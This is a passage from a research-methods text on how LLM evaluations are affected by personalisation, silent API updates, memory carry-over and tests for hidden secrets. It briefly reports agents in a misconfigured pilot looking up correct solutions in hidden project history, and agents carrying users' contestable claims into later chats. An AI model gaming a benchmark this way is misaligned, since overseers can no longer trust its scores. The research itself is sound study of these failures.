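To separate the readings, researchers could give the same interview to a model playing a junior doctor. If pressure, vigilance and fear of failure were just as common, the themes would come from the interview rather than from how models describe themselves. Khadangi and colleagues suggest a similar test in which the model takes on a different AI's identity. Researchers could also look for the themes in new chats about ordinary tasks. The study did include unrelated tasks, such as calculating a train's speed, but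 always with the interview set-up in the context. More interviews of this sort cannot settle whether the anxiety scores reflect a state of any kind.

### Stateless access and logged-in accounts

Most researchers send prompts through a developer interface, where the model receives nothing about the user. Chatbot users are usually logged in, and the software may add notes from earlier chats or other personal information. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared these two settings in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who pasted thirteen prompts into their own accounts and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the developer interface.

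Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies. On all nine, the replies from users' accounts were more varied than those through the developer interface. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of replies through the developer interface but in 35% of replies from users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. More calls through the developer interface would have made the 93% more precise but would not have revealed this difference.

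The study attributes this to personalisation, but a chat app also adds its own instructions and may use different sampling settings. To isolate personalisation, the researchers would need a third group to enter the prompts in the same app with memory and other personal settings switched off.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo simulated users by adding either a real user's past conversations or a short user profile to the prompt. They ran 514 questions from MMLU, a knowledge test, with ten simulated users of each kind. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any ordinary run, where the prompt had no personal information. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with past conversations added gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten ordinary runs. Some of this is chance, since an answer with a probability of 5% will be missing from ten runs about 60% of the time. Comparing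 a second set of ten ordinary runs with the first would show how much.

Adapting to a user could also affect how a chatbot answers questionnaires. Fedorinina and colleagues asked fifteen people to fill in questionnaires and then give the same questionnaires to the chatbot they had used for at least six months. Across forty scales, each person's scores correlated with their chatbot's, with coefficients from 0.44 to 0.88. However, some scales get high scores from almost everyone, which is enough to produce a positive correlation between any person and any chatbot. A higher correlation with people's own chatbots than with other people's would be evidence of adaptation.

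### When a hosted model changes during a study

The company that hosts a model can replace it or change its instructions without changing its name. Suppose a researcher runs sessions with a trauma story in March and with a neutral text in May. If the company updated the model in April, the difference in scores could come from the story, the update or both. The simplest protection is to run both conditions in random order throughout the study, so that an update affects them equally. Khadangi and colleagues balanced their conditions across blocks of data collection partly for this reason.

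Comparisons between dates need more than this, because the date and the model version change together. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers tell the public about such changes. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but the documentation of only five includes names that stay fixed to one version, and only two providers publish a list showing which version each general name currently refers to. Over nineteen months, the name "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of models across ten documented releases. None of the seven providers with a consumer chatbot discloses exactly which version the chatbot is running. This lack of disclosure also limits the comparison between developer access and users' accounts, since nobody outside the companies can confirm that both used the same version of GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

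Researchers can use version pinning, which means requesting a fixed version of a model instead of its general name. This should keep the weights the same, but the provider may still change safety filters, hidden instructions or the numerical precision at which the model runs. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders verify that the model answering their requests is the one described in its safety report. Researchers who need certainty can download an open model and run it themselves.

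They can also monitor a hosted model with a reference prompt, a fixed request they send again and again to see whether the replies change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used the single letter "x". Some services return the logarithm of the probability of each likely next token, and these values shift slightly when almost anything about the model changes. For two batches of replies, the researchers average the value for each token i and calculate

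$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

They then shuffle the replies between the batches many times. If shuffling rarely gives an S as large as the original, the model has probably changed. On small open models, this test often detected a single step of further training.

The researchers sent the letter every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each a single model at one provider. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, about 15% of those tested. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks costs 14 cents. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return these probabilities.

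Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that needs only the text of the replies. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply. If d is the difference between the two tokens' raw scores and τ is the temperature, the higher-scoring token wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 0.01, two replies with tied scores each appear 50% of the time, but if their scores differ by 0.05, the higher-scoring one appears 99.3% of the time. A small change in the weights can therefore turn a mixture of two replies into the same reply every time. The researchers find prompts with nearly tied replies by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one reply. The method worked on most of the 131 endpoints they tried, but it needs a low temperature,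 which many of the newest hosted models no longer allow.

Changes can also affect only some requests. According to Chauvin and colleagues, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. A researcher who ran three sessions in that period might have seen no faulty replies, or mostly faulty ones.

Researchers can use the study's own baseline to check whether the behaviour under study has changed. They can't tell this from a changed reply to the letter "x". Suppose a model's anxiety score after a trauma story rises from 60 in March to 68 in June, while its score without the story rises from 30 to 36. The story added 30 points in March and 32 in June, so most of the 8-point rise has nothing to do with the story.

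Even a pinned version is available only until the provider retires it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its developer interface in April 2026, though Abraham and Bucknall note that Amazon's service listed it until September. Once no service offers a model, researchers have to repeat the study on a newer one, which tests whether the behaviour recurs across versions but can't check the original result.

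## Testing whether one conversation affects the next

If a model gives anxious answers on Monday and again on Thursday, this is carry-over only if Monday's conversation helped cause Thursday's answers. That can happen only if something brings material from Monday into Thursday's context or changes the weights in between, so a researcher should start by listing the ways the system could do either.

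### Channels for carry-over

| Channel | What reaches the later conversation | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory feature | Notes about the user | Switch memory off or use a new account |
| Files an agent writes and rereads | Notes, scripts, saved procedures | Restore a clean copy of the workspace |
| Context kept open across tasks | The earlier transcript or a summary of it | Start a new conversation |
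| The environment | Changed calendars, sent emails, edited code | Restore the environment |
| Further training | Changed weights | Use a copy from before the training |

Coding agents, programs that let a model edit files and run commands, differ a lot in what they keep between tasks. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of their source code, lists five agents that keep no memory between tasks and five that do. In Cline and Gemini CLI, the model writes lasting instructions for itself. Codex CLI has a background process that extracts memories without the model selecting them, and OpenCode stores whole sessions so that users can resume them. Several agents without memory still load a file of instructions written by the user. Such a file can make a behaviour recur in every session, but it carries nothing over from one session to the next, because its contents don't depend on what happened earlier.

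The experimenter's test setup can also carry effects from one conversation to the next. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, uses a simulated user that remembers how the agent treated it. If the agent was curt on Monday, the simulated user might write more coldly on Thursday and get colder replies, even if the agent's memory is empty.

### Persistence of the model and of the system

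A deployed assistant can keep a behaviour for months without any change to the model inside it. If deleting its saved notes ends the behaviour, then the behaviour was stored in the system around the model rather than in the model itself.

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a user made a contestable claim during a five-turn chat, for example that discarding belongings is never correct. The researchers then erased the conversation history and asked three neutral questions in a new chat. Only notes the agent had saved could carry the claim into the new chat. The researchers measured how often the later answers still relied on the claim, and called this downstream failure.

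GLM-5.1's downstream failure rate was 69.6% in Hermes-Agent and 20.7% in OpenClaw. The agent had saved the claim in 59.5% of runs in Hermes-Agent and 26.6% in OpenClaw. A result from only one of these programs would be badly misleading if reported as a result about the model in general.

Saving the claim doesn't explain all the differences between programs. MiniMax-M2.7 saved it about equally often in Hermes-Agent (28.7%) and OpenClaw (29.8%), but its failure rate was 37.5% in Hermes-Agent and 76.2% in OpenClaw. Even if every OpenClaw run with a saved note failed, runs without one would still account for 46.4 of the 76.2 points. The claim had no way to reach the second chat in those runs, so an agent can side with a claim it has never seen if the question is leading.

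Across all models, the failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. Because the agent chose when to save, the notes may not account for the whole difference. A model that finds a claim convincing may be more likely both to save it and to agree with it in a new chat, even without the note. Mao and colleagues got better causal evidence by editing the stored notes themselves for one model, MiniMax-M3. This lowered the failure rate on questions in the same domain from 36.3% to 30.3% in Hermes-Agent and from 37.9% to 31.6% in OpenClaw. These reductions are much smaller than the 32.5-point gap between saved and unsaved claims, but the averages include runs in which the agent had saved nothing.

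Pulipaka and colleagues avoided the problem of choice by writing the notes themselves. They gave eighteen models sets of notes along with questions that the notes should not have affected. The median failure rate was 53% when the notes came from an unrelated area of the user's life and 97% when they contained beliefs the model might endorse to please the user. The researchers had searched for combinations that made models fail, so these rates don't describe everyday use. Because there was no first conversation, the experiment shows that notes can affect a model's answers, but not how often an ordinary conversation would produce such notes.

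### A two-by-two design

To measure the whole path from one conversation to the next, the researcher has to randomise both the first conversation and the later access to memory:

1. Set up many identical accounts or workspaces with empty memories.
2. Randomly give each one an inducing first session, such as a chat about an ambush, or a control session of the same length on a neutral subject. Leave the memory feature on, so that it can save notes in both conditions.
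3. After the first session, randomly switch memory on or off for the second. Doing this earlier could change the first session as well.
4. Open a new conversation with the same words in every condition and take the measurement. Neither the ambush nor the neutral subject should appear in the new messages.
5. Compare the effect of the first session when memory is on with its effect when memory is off.

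If the second session includes several questions, the researcher can ask each one in a separate copy of the account. Otherwise the system could save a note about the first question that affects its answer to the second. *Why Bother Me Again?* uses a similar method, in which test questions branch from a saved checkpoint and nothing from them is saved to any memory.

Writing Ȳ for the mean score in the second session, the estimate is

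$$\hat\Delta = \big(\bar Y_{\text{story, on}} - \bar Y_{\text{control, on}}\big) - \big(\bar Y_{\text{story, off}} - \bar Y_{\text{control, off}}\big)$$

The first bracket is the carry-over with memory on. The second is the carry-over with memory off, which should be zero apart from chance if memory was the only way one conversation could affect the next. A value clearly different from zero would suggest another route, such as a file the researcher forgot to delete.

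Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a researcher runs fifty pairs of sessions in each of the four conditions, uses the anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, and finds a standard deviation of 8 in every condition.

| Mean score in second session (invented) | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| After the ambush chat | 41.0 | 31.5 |
| After the neutral chat | 34.0 | 31.0 |
| Difference | 7.0 | 0.5 |

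The estimate is 7.0 − 0.5, or 6.5 points. Each pair of sessions counts as one observation, so the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{4 \times \frac{8^2}{50}} = 2.26$$

and the 95% interval runs from 2.1 to 10.9. In this imaginary study, the ambush chat raised the later score, and it did so through memory.

Without the neutral chats, the researcher would have compared 41.0 with 31.5 and reported an effect of 9.5 points. But 3 of those points also appear after the neutral chat, so they come from having any notes at all. Real systems can behave this way. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCompanion*, released ten people's conversations with an AI companion, totalling 27,218 messages, and gave models the same earlier messages under two labels. Calling them "memories" rather than "earlier messages" made the models refer back to them more often, by 10 to 14 percentage points, including in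 replies that had no use for them.

Comparing only the two memory-on conditions would give a standard error of 1.6. The full design, which adds the memory-off conditions, needs four times as many pairs in total to match that precision. If researchers run an open model on their own machines and can inspect everything in its context, a few memory-off sessions may be enough to check the set-up. With a commercial app, they usually can't see the full context, so the full design is worth the extra pairs.

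It also helps to keep a copy of the notes after each first session. Suppose the software saved a note about the ambush in thirty of the fifty story sessions that had memory on for the second session, and in none of the control sessions. Comparing those thirty sessions with the other twenty would bring back the problem of choice, because the thirty conversations may have differed in other ways. If the story can affect the second session only through such a note, we can instead divide the overall effect by the share of sessions that produced one:

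$$\frac{6.5}{30/50} = 10.8$$

So each saved note would have raised the score by about 11 points on average. A more direct test would copy one of the notes into the memories of randomly chosen new accounts and a neutral note into the rest.

### Showing that the memory channel works

If the two groups in the memory-on condition get the same score, the first conversation may have no lasting influence, or the software may have failed to save a note or to retrieve it. A positive control, a test in which the effect should appear if the software works, can distinguish these possibilities.

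For example, the user could mention in every first session that her dog is called Biscuit. At the end of the second session, or in a fork of it, she asks for the dog's name. If the model answers correctly in 48 of 50 sessions with memory on and in none with memory off, then memory carries information between sessions and turning it off stops this. If the model can't name the dog with memory on, the equal anxiety scores are uninformative.

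This control is a little too easy. Some software retrieves only notes that seem relevant to the question, and a question about the dog matches the note about the dog much better than "Rate how tense you are" matches a note about an ambush. A second control should therefore require a memory without mentioning it, such as a request for dinner ideas from a user who said earlier that she was vegetarian. Pulipaka and colleagues include a hundred questions that require saved memories, so that a model can't look safe by ignoring every note. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on questions where models should ignore memories, but Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using memories when they were needed.

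Results on companion chatbots show why a positive control matters. ANCHOR, a benchmark by Venkit and colleagues (2026), tests whether a companion stays consistent over time, using 2,008 conversations, 27 personas and three memory configurations. Behnam and colleagues report that its "trajectory accuracy" was 44.4% and that recall of the user's state was near chance in all three configurations. If a companion can't recall how its user was feeling, finding no carry-over of the user's mood is weak evidence about systems whose memory works.

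Memory may also rarely matter in real conversations. In a random sample of messages from RealCompanion, only 3.4% depended on something outside the current thread. If a researcher used ordinary messages in the second session, even a strong effect of memory on those few replies would barely change the average.

### What happens without resets

In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) studied how earlier tasks can affect later ones when an agent does several in one conversation. Most tests of agents reset everything between tasks. The researchers took two such tests and ran the tasks both separately and in sequence, without changing the tasks or the grading.

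The first test, GAIA2, simulates a smartphone with email, messages, contacts and a calendar. The experiment used 255 of its tasks, arranged in 20 sequences of 4 to 20 tasks. Conversation history, memory, files and the contents of the apps carried over from one task to the next. The second test, SWE-Bench Pro, consists of real problems in software projects. Its 420 tasks formed 11 sequences of up to 40 tasks, one sequence for each project. The conversation and the agent's home folder carried over, but the project's code was reset to the correct starting version before each task.

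The researchers ran each GAIA2 task five times and each SWE-Bench Pro task three times in both settings. The table gives average success rates, with 95% margins of error for the change.

| Test and model | Separate tasks | In sequence | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 Search, Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 86.2% | −1.4 ± 4.6 |
| GAIA2 Search, GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 92.1% | +1.9 ± 3.0 |
| GAIA2 Search, DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3% | 76.0% | −5.3 ± 3.8 |
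| GAIA2 Execution, Opus 4.6 | 83.2% | 80.2% | −3.0 ± 5.3 |
| GAIA2 Execution, GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 68.2% | −2.7 ± 4.3 |
| GAIA2 Execution, DeepSeek v4 Pro | 70.1% | 63.8% | −6.3 ± 7.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | 50.2% | −0.8 ± 0.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | 53.6% | −0.2 ± 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% | 44.3% | −6.1 ± 2.7 |

SWE-Bench Pro provides the clearest evidence that models can score alike on separate tasks but diverge when the tasks run in sequence. DeepSeek v4 Pro was less than a point behind Opus 4.6 on separate tasks and almost six points behind in sequence. On GAIA2 Execution, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro were also level on separate tasks and 4.4 points apart in sequence, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure that either model's score really changed. Froger and colleagues calculated the margins for these changes by resampling whole sequences,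 because forty tasks in one conversation are not independent observations.

An agent's average score can stay nearly the same while its results become less consistent. GPT-5.4's average on SWE-Bench Pro fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell from 44.5% to 36.9%. The agent builds up a different history in each run of a sequence, which may help it with a task in one run and hurt its performance on the same task in another.

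All three models also wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens per task. On GAIA2 the reduction began with the second task, long before the context was full. On SWE-Bench Pro the models inspected fewer files and started editing sooner. After the software summarised a long history, they wrote more again. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, rose from 29% to 46% of the tokens it used on separate tasks. This suggests that the detailed history caused some of the reduction. In programming sessions, however, Ding and colleagues found that summarising the context did not reliably undo changes in how models talk about themselves.

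Saved files carried mistakes as well as useful work into later tasks. In one GAIA2 sequence, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed in its home folder, and the agent reused it in later tasks. Across 1,574 runs, scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. The agents chose which kind to write, so part of the gap could be because they used fixed limits more often on harder tasks.

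Froger and colleagues measured the combined effect of everything that carried over, without separating the conversation from the files or the changed apps. A researcher could separate them by keeping the conversation and deleting the home folder in one condition, and doing the reverse in another. Froger and colleagues also tested whether the models just needed a larger context window. With one million tokens instead of 200,000, so that almost the whole history stayed in view, all three models did worse on SWE-Bench Pro. DeepSeek v4 Pro fell 15.1 points below its score on separate tasks.

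A failed pilot run shows that resetting agents between tasks can hide behavior that develops across tasks. The researchers had misconfigured the software, and agents working in sequence discovered they could look up the correct solutions in a project's hidden history. By the third task they succeeded every time. Agents that started fresh on each task never did this, because each reset erased what they had learned.

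### When training changes the model

In all these cases, clearing the context, notes, files and environment would remove the effect. But the models that Betley and colleagues trained on flawed code can still give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, even to someone who opens a new account with no memory. Schulz and Scheuber count this result of the training as a lasting state.

A researcher can tell the two cases apart by swapping parts of the system. If saved notes cause the behaviour, giving them to an unmodified copy of the model should reproduce it, and deleting them should end it. If training on flawed code causes it, deleting the notes should make no difference, but replacing the trained weights with the original ones should end it. The researcher also needs a control copy trained on harmless but equally unusual data, to rule out that any unusual training would produce the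 behaviour.

A test in a new conversation can miss a lasting change if that conversation is too short or too simple to reveal it. Froger and colleagues trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a 30-billion-weight model, by rewarding it for success on smartphone tasks. In their main method, Seq-RL, each training example contained a history of about 100,000 tokens followed by six new tasks. The reward for each task also depended on how well the model did on later ones. They then tested the model on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, though the reward training had included no programming tasks.

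| Version of Muse Glimmer-30B | Separate tasks | In sequence | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Trained on single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Trained on single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Seq-RL | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

The Seq-RL version scored 16.4 points higher than the original on tasks given in sequence, but only 2.2 points higher on separate tasks, which is well within the margin of error. Every sequence began from a clean state, so the improvement was in the weights, but it became visible only in a long conversation. Most of the improvement seems to come from training with long histories, because the version trained on single tasks after such a history did almost as well.

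To test whether a trained-in behaviour lasts, a researcher has to recreate the conditions in which it appears and run a copy of the model without that training under the same conditions. If the trained model becomes gloomy only after fifty messages about work, asking it one question in a new chat would wrongly suggest that the training had no effect.

### What to report

Readers can't judge a claim about carry-over without knowing which channels were open. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a fourteen-item checklist called GUIDE-LLM. To choose the items, 68 experts rated candidates, and then 80 experts voted on a revised list. An item needed more than two-thirds of the votes to be included.

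In item B.5 of *GUIDE-LLM*, researchers report whether their sessions had persistent memory across interactions ("yes", "no" or "not applicable"). *GUIDE-LLM* warns that, unless memory is disabled, other chat windows or earlier conversations may influence the output. In item B.2, researchers report whether they used a continuing chat or separate requests. Readers need both answers, because researchers can turn memory off and still ask all their questions in one long conversation.

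*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) has a good example of a completed entry. Under B.5 it states that no conversation history carried over between requests, and under B.2 that each request went through an official developer interface and contained a single user message. The B.5 statement alone doesn't rule out that a memory feature inserted notes, but the B.2 statement makes this very unlikely.

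A study of carry-over should report more than a single "yes" or "no" for memory, because memory is on in some conditions and off in others. Researchers should give the setting for each session, state whether they restored files and the environment, and publish both the first conversation and the notes that were in memory when the second session began. GUIDE-LLM lists conversation transcripts only as an optional item because they did not get enough votes, but without the transcripts nobody can check whether a saved note reflects what the user said. Mao and colleagues found that in 38.8% of runs, the note presented the claim with more authority than the user had given it.

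## Testing for a state the model holds but never states

Researchers can read a saved note or a transcript to see what one conversation passed to the next. Testing for a state that never appears in text is harder. In a simple case, a user tells a chatbot to think of a number between 1 and 10 and keep it secret. The chatbot usually replies that it has one, but that reply is the natural continuation of the conversation whether or not it has chosen a number.

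In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) discuss the problem using Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. They argue that a model in the first role doesn't pick an object at the start but produces each answer to fit the earlier ones, so many objects remain possible. When the user gives up and asks for the object, the model names one that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits, whereas a person who had thought of an object at the start would name the same one every time.

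Naming the same object every time is only weak evidence that the model chose it early. Once the answers describe a small furry pet that runs on a wheel, most models would probably name a hamster even if they had picked nothing at the start.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes the argument more exact by having two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, choose secretly from ten numbered options and respond only with "DONE". When Shkolnikov then asked for the choice, the answers were spread over all ten options. Every game had the same text up to and including "DONE", and therefore the same values inside the model, so the differences between the answers must have arisen later.

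This rules out a secret that differs between games with the same text, but the wording of the request could still produce the same secret every time.

### The sum-to-one identity

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, derived a prediction that any hidden number has to satisfy. Let X be the number, fixed before the question comes, and suppose a researcher asks "Is it i?" in a separate game for each candidate i from 1 to n. An honest model answers yes only if X is i, so

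$$P(\text{yes} \mid i) = P(X = i)$$

X has to be one of the n candidates, so these probabilities add up to 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{yes} \mid i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(X = i) = 1$$

For example, a player who picks 7 in 60% of games and 3 in the rest will say yes to 7 in 60% of games, to 3 in 40%, and never to anything else.

Huang and colleagues tested seventeen models released up to April 2025, with ten candidates and 200 trials for each. Eleven models had sums below 0.05. They had agreed to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then denied nearly every number in that range. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64, Llama 3.1 8B 0.98 and Llama 3.1 405B 1.195. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, but the standard error is about 0.06, so the difference from 1 could be chance.

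GPT-4o's good result disappeared when the researchers changed the number of candidates:

| Candidates | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of "yes" rates | 0 | 2.18 | 1.60 | 0.92 | 2.025 | 1.085 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.005 |

With three candidates, the model said yes 73% of the time on average, and with twenty it hardly ever did. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were judging how likely a guess was to be right. That would explain the many denials with twenty or more candidates, but not why GPT-4o also denied both numbers when there were only two.

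### Passing the test without a number

A sum other than 1 means that the model has no fixed number or does not answer honestly and accurately. A sum of 1 does not show that the model has a fixed number, because a program with no number can produce the same result. If it says yes to each of the n questions with probability 1/n, its sum is n × 1/n, or exactly 1.

The rates for individual numbers are more informative than their sum. The text before the question was the same in every trial, including the model's scripted reply that it had thought of a number, so any hidden number would also have to be the same. The model should then always answer yes to that number and never to the others. GPT-4o answered yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raised the rate for 7 to 89.5% and brought the sum to 0.985. But a low temperature turns any leaning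 towards yes or no into a nearly constant answer, so this is not evidence that GPT-4o held 7 as a hidden number.

Another way to catch the random program is to ask about all ten numbers in forks of the same game. A player with a fixed number says yes exactly once. The random program does so with probability

$$10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{9} = 0.39$$

We can calculate from GPT-4o's rates at the normal temperature that it would say yes exactly once in about 49% of games, never in 24%, and more than once in the rest.

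### Hangman on several forks

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tests models in this way and also proves a limit on what they can do. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and tells the player where each guessed letter occurs. Suppose the player knows that a six-letter word has an A in third place, a T in sixth, and no D. The word could be "planet" or "quaint". The player now guesses L. The host must reveal the second letter if the word is "planet", or say there is no L if it is "quaint".

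A model that depends only on the visible conversation has the same probabilities for its reply in both cases:

$$y_t \sim p(y \mid w, H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here H is the conversation so far and x is the new guess. Neither contains the word, so if at least two words remain possible and the correct reply to x differs between them, the model's reply can't be reliably right for both. Making the reply random doesn't help, because its distribution is the same in both cases.

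Baldelli and colleagues conclude that such a model cannot both keep its word secret and stay consistent with a fixed word. Their proof supports a slightly narrower conclusion, because it only rules out doing both for whichever word a host happens to choose, which is what people expect when they ask for a new game. A model whose weights made it answer every game as if the word were "planet" would still keep the secret and never contradict itself.

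The experiment used four open models and two tasks. The model either hosted Hangman or played a patient with a secret illness so that a medical student could practise diagnosis. After four turns, the researchers forked the conversation. In one fork they asked for the secret, and in others they asked about five candidates that all fitted the conversation, including the secret the model had named in the first fork. To pass, the model had to confirm that secret, deny the other four, and not have revealed it before the fork.

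| Hangman games passed, out of 50 | Conversation only | Hidden reasoning kept | Private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

A program that confirmed each candidate with probability 1/5 would pass 8% of games (0.2 × 0.8⁴), so the rates in the first column are close to what guessing would produce. GPT-OSS 20B mostly failed by denying all five candidates, including the one it had named, while GPT-OSS 120B often failed in Hangman by confirming several words.

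In the diagnosis task, the same models passed 2% to 26% of games when they had only the conversation to work from. Private notes raised the pass rate to 96% for GPT-OSS 120B but only to 18% for Qwen3 32B. Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness during the conversation, which counts as a failure but is different from forgetting it.

Passing the test does not show when the model chose the word. It might start with no word and come to favour "planet" only after the player has found the A and the T. Also forking the game before those guesses would show whether the model already named "planet" at that point.

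### Five games of Bulls and Cows

In Hangman, a contradiction may take many turns to appear. It appears sooner in Bulls and Cows, the game Kocakir and Ugurdag chose. The host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits and scores each guess. A score of +a −b means that a digits are in the right place and b digits are in the number but in the wrong place. If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and the guess 45987 scores −2.

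There are 27,216 possible secrets, so a computer can list all those that fit the answers so far. If none are left, the host's answers contradict each other. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT Voice in Turkish on 26 November 2026. A program chose each guess at random from the numbers still possible.

| Game | First contradiction | Numbers possible just before | Number ChatGPT named at the end |
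|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn 4 | 3 | 12450, which contradicts 8 of its 8 answers |
| 2 | Turn 5 | 2 | 46780, which contradicts 5 of 6 |
| 3 | Turn 5 | 30 | 63751, which contradicts 4 of 5 |
| 4 | Turn 7 | 1 | 34785, which contradicts 5 of 7 |
| 5 | Turn 6 | 2 | None, as it said it had forgotten |

ChatGPT claimed to have a number in mind in every game. In the fourth game, 73685 was the only number consistent with its first six answers, but when the program guessed it, ChatGPT answered +2 instead of +5. In the fifth game, it answered +1 −3 five times in a row, which looks more like copying its previous answer than scoring each guess.

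Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated hosts that have no number. A host that gives each guess a plausible score but ignores its earlier answers contradicts itself in 52% of games by turn 4 and in 79% by turn 5. Contradictions still occur in 12% of games when the host takes its earlier answers into account on 95% of turns, in 24% when it does so on 90% of turns, and in 41% when it does so on 80%. The turns on which ChatGPT first contradicted itself best fit a host that takes its earlier answers into account on about 30% of turns, but five games are too few to estimate that rate precisely.

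### Contradictions from bad arithmetic

A host with a fixed number will also contradict itself if it scores guesses incorrectly. Comparing two five-digit numbers is easy to get wrong, and Kocakir and Ugurdag did not measure how well ChatGPT Voice scores guesses against a number it has been given.

Huang and colleagues ran such a control in another game. GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing its size, weight and other properties with those of familiar things. It could contradict itself by saying that the object was heavier than an elephant and later that it was lighter than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. It still did so in 79% when the researchers told it the object at every step, and in 72.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings of the objects. So GPT-4o would probably have contradicted itself in most of those games even if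 it had chosen an object and remembered it.

A contradiction therefore shows that the model had no fixed choice, answered inaccurately, or answered dishonestly. To attribute the contradiction to the lack of a fixed choice, a researcher must also run games in which the number is in the model's context. In Bulls and Cows, the software could insert a number there that the player can't see. If the model then scored almost every guess correctly, scoring errors would no longer explain the contradictions in ordinary games.

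### A host with no secret that never slips

A model may instead get through a whole game without contradicting itself. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe a host that would always do so without holding a fixed number. On each turn it picks a random number that fits its earlier answers, scores the guess against that number, and then discards it.

Let C₀ be the set of all 27,216 secrets and C_t the set of those that still fit after turn t. Since the host picks at random from C_{t−1}, the probability of its answer on turn t is the share of C_{t−1} that would give the same answer. The probability of all its answers is

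$$\frac{|C_1|}{|C_0|} \times \frac{|C_2|}{|C_1|} \times \dots \times \frac{|C_t|}{|C_{t-1}|} = \frac{|C_t|}{|C_0|}$$

An honest host picks one secret at random before the game. It gives this series of answers only if its secret is in C_t, so the probability of the series is also |C_t|/|C₀|. In the first ChatGPT game, the number of possible secrets fell from 27,216 to 3,864, then 186, then 3, so each host would give those three answers with probability 3/27,216. If the player then gives up, each host is equally likely to name any of the three remaining numbers.

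The two hosts therefore produce the same distribution of outcomes in every game, including its length and the final number, so playing more games doesn't help tell them apart. In the simulations, games with either host took 5.92 guesses on average.

Forking the conversation distinguishes the honest host from the host without a secret. If three numbers remain and the player asks for the secret in two forks, the honest host names the same number in both, while the host without a secret does so only a third of the time.

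A dishonest host could be harder to catch. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated one that always gives the answer that leaves the most numbers possible. It never contradicts itself, and its games last 8.37 guesses on average. If it always follows the same rule, asking it the same thing twice reveals nothing. The player would have to continue the forks with different guesses and compare the numbers the host names at the end. An honest host names the same number in every fork.

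Huang and colleagues gave models a number trick that has the same weakness as an ordinary game. The user tells the model to think of four numbers, then to repeat, move and remove some of them, and to set one aside. If the model follows the steps, the last number left equals the one it set aside. DeepSeek-R1 got this right in all 150 games. But its earlier turns were scripted replies such as "Okay! I've got 4 numbers", and the model reasoned only after the final question, so it could have invented four numbers at that point and worked through the trick from the beginning.

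### When the secret is written down

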